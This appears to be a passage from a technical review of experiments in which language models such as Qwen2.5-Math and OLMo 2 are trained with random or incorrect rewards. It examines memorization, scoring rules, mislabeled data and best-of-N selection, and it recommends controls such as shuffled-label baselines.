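They also found that the chat format used in testing lowered the initial scores of the Qwen base models, which had never been trained on it. On MATH-500, much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only restored the score it already had without that format.

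Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the model. As training with incorrect rewards continued, the model assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of questions and answers. That is what they would expect if it were recalling answers rather than reasoning towards them. They traced the recall to a few middle layers, where strengthening or weakening particular neurons raised or lowered the score on leaked questions.

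Memorization can't be the whole explanation. Scores on LiveMathBench rose slightly too, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest the model was learning the answer format or using abilities it already had. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done by recalling memorized answers.

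### Abilities within reach of the starting model

Mao and colleagues tested random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, with versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in its development. Mid-training is a later stage with more carefully chosen data, including similar problems. The gains below are averages over four runs with correct rewards and eight with coin-flip rewards.

| Version of the model | Initial accuracy | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with coin flips |
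|---|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pre-training | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Start of mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 points | 26.8 points |

Reachability is the researchers' term for what further training can achieve from a model's starting point. On this account, the early version lacks the skills, the second has them but needs correct rewards to start using them, and the third is so close to using them that random changes are sometimes enough.

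One experiment separated the effect of the model from the effect of its training data by training the second and third versions on identical answers with identical coin flips. On answers written by the third version, the third gained 13.7 points on average and the second gained 2.9. On answers written by the second, the third gained 4.5 and the second gained 0.6. The third version gained more in both cases, so something about the model itself made it more responsive.

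Part of the average gain may come from the low starting score. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5. If random changes are as likely to help as to harm, a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. The eight individual runs fit this pattern, with four ending between 59% and 77.5% and four between 2.5% and 17.5%.

The gains were also unreliable later in mid-training. Across twelve versions from this stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than ten points on average.

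In another test, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one of 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. They conclude that the instruction supplies useful information even though the rewards don't. But the average score fell from 20.5% to 17.5% with the instruction, so the instruction made the results more varied but no better overall.

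Measured improvement also depends on the scoring rule. The main scoring method accepted a number found almost anywhere in the response, and by that method 15 coin-flip runs from mid-training ended at 50% or higher. Under a stricter rule that required the answer on its own line in the requested form, all 15 fell below 50% and 11 scored zero. Some untrained models could instead score too low, because they answered the question and then invented another, whose number the scorer might pick up. For one version of OLMo 3, counting only the first part of the response raised the initial score from 15.5% to 53%, so a model that only learned to stop sooner would appear to have learned arithmetic.

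### When labels marked wrong are right

Unlike a coin flip, which is uninformative by design, a set of labels that researchers believe to be wrong may include some that are right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the supposedly wrong answers from Shao and colleagues' experiment. In a first sample of 20, eight were right. Some had been labeled wrong because the answer key listed only one of several valid answers, and others because the checker didn't recognize the same answer in a different form.

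They then checked the whole set:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem.
2. A program compared the supposedly wrong answer with that list.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches that the program had missed because of formatting.
4. The researchers inspected samples by hand and refined the instructions until a new sample of 100 contained no mistakes.

This process removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems. About 2,500 of the original labels must therefore have matched a valid answer, so the feedback contained a good deal of correct information, though it was supposed to contain none.

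Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on the remaining, truly wrong answers than after training on correct ones. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two sets of competition problems. Rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, worked as well or better. Given several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved fewer than the untrained model did.

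The right answers hidden in the original set probably explain only a small part of the original result. In the original experiment, training on "wrong" labels scored within 5.0 points of training on correct labels on MATH-500. Removing the right answers widened the gap to 9.0 points. If the two experiments are comparable, the hidden answers account for about 4 of the 24.1 points.

Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid, but their correction applies to the incorrect-label experiment, and they didn't repeat the one with coin flips. Their "random annotations" were an answer key of random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. A response that matches this key is rewarded but is nearly always wrong, so the key is worse than a coin flip. Training with it left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy.

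They also studied human errors in BIRD, a set of questions paired with database queries. Models train on it to translate questions into queries, a task called Text2SQL. The researchers checked 600 training examples by hand and found errors in 372 (62%). They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original examples and on corrected versions, then tested the models on separately corrected questions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

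Cai and colleagues' correction for noisy rewards didn't consistently help, and models trained with it on the original examples stayed 5.1 to 16.3 points behind. The correction assumes that errors are random, but an ambiguous question or a misread database produces the same wrong reward on every attempt.

### Information from choosing the best run

Correct answers can also influence a result after training. If researchers train eight models with coin-flip rewards and keep the one with the best test score, their choice depends on the test's correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing one of N models adds at most log₂ N bits of information about the correct answers (3 bits for eight models), because the choice is only a number from 1 to N.

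About 415 labels from a rater who is right 55% of the time can carry at most three bits, but three bits can change a score a lot. Across the twelve mid-training versions of OLMo 2, runs with coin-flip rewards gained 3.7 points on average, while the best of each set of eight gained an average of 37.5. The chosen models may really be better than the others, but the coin flips carried no information about which models those were.

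If final scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of only 5 points, the best of eight runs will typically score about 7 points above the mean, even if training doesn't change the mean.

Every further choice adds to the total. A researcher who also picks the best of five checkpoints within each run is choosing among 40 models, which allows up to 5.3 bits. In Mao and colleagues' mid-training experiments, 15 of 96 coin-flip runs ended at 50% accuracy or higher, but 35 reached that level at some scheduled test during training.

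Choosing the training settings can also add information. Mao and colleagues chose theirs after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs that compared 34 configurations. Picking one of 34 can add up to 5.1 bits, and they note that their 3-bit limit leaves out earlier choices of this kind.

### Controls for a weak-feedback experiment

The most direct control is to train a second set of models on shuffled labels. If a checker passes three of eight answers to a question, the control gives three passes to randomly chosen answers from the same eight. The questions and the mix of rewards stay the same, but the rewards no longer depend on which answers the checker passed. Any gain from formatting, clipping or luck should then appear in both sets, so the difference between them estimates how much the labels contributed. Coin flips are a slightly cruder version of this control. In Shao and colleagues' main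 experiment, the gain was 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with coin flips, so by this measure correct rewards contributed 7.7 points, about a quarter of the total gain.

With near-chance labels, the difference will usually be smaller and harder to detect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, each set needs about 8s²/d² runs for a true difference of d points to equal two standard errors. For a standard deviation of 5 points and a difference of 2, that is 50 runs with the real labels and 50 with shuffled ones, while many published comparisons use five or fewer.

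Shuffling doesn't control for memorized questions. A small amount of real feedback might help a model recall more answers without making it better at new problems. The test items should be newer than the model's training data or freshly generated, and researchers can check older items for memorization by asking the model to complete them from partial text. The scoring rule should also be the same before and after training, and the untrained model should be tested with the best available prompt.

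Results from one model family may not apply to another, so the experiment should include several. A trial with random rewards shows which models are most suitable. OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training gained 79.5 points from correct rewards and only 4.3 from coin flips, so a large improvement in that model would be hard to explain without information from the labels. A 20-point gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B could be almost no evidence that information got through. Models in the same family can also respond differently, since Chen and colleagues' distilled Llama improved under random rewards where ordinary Llama models had not.

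Finally, test scores shouldn't influence which result the researchers report. They can choose the settings and the stopping point on separate problems, then report the average and spread of test scores across all runs. If they want to show the best of eight runs, they should compare it with the best of eight runs on shuffled labels.
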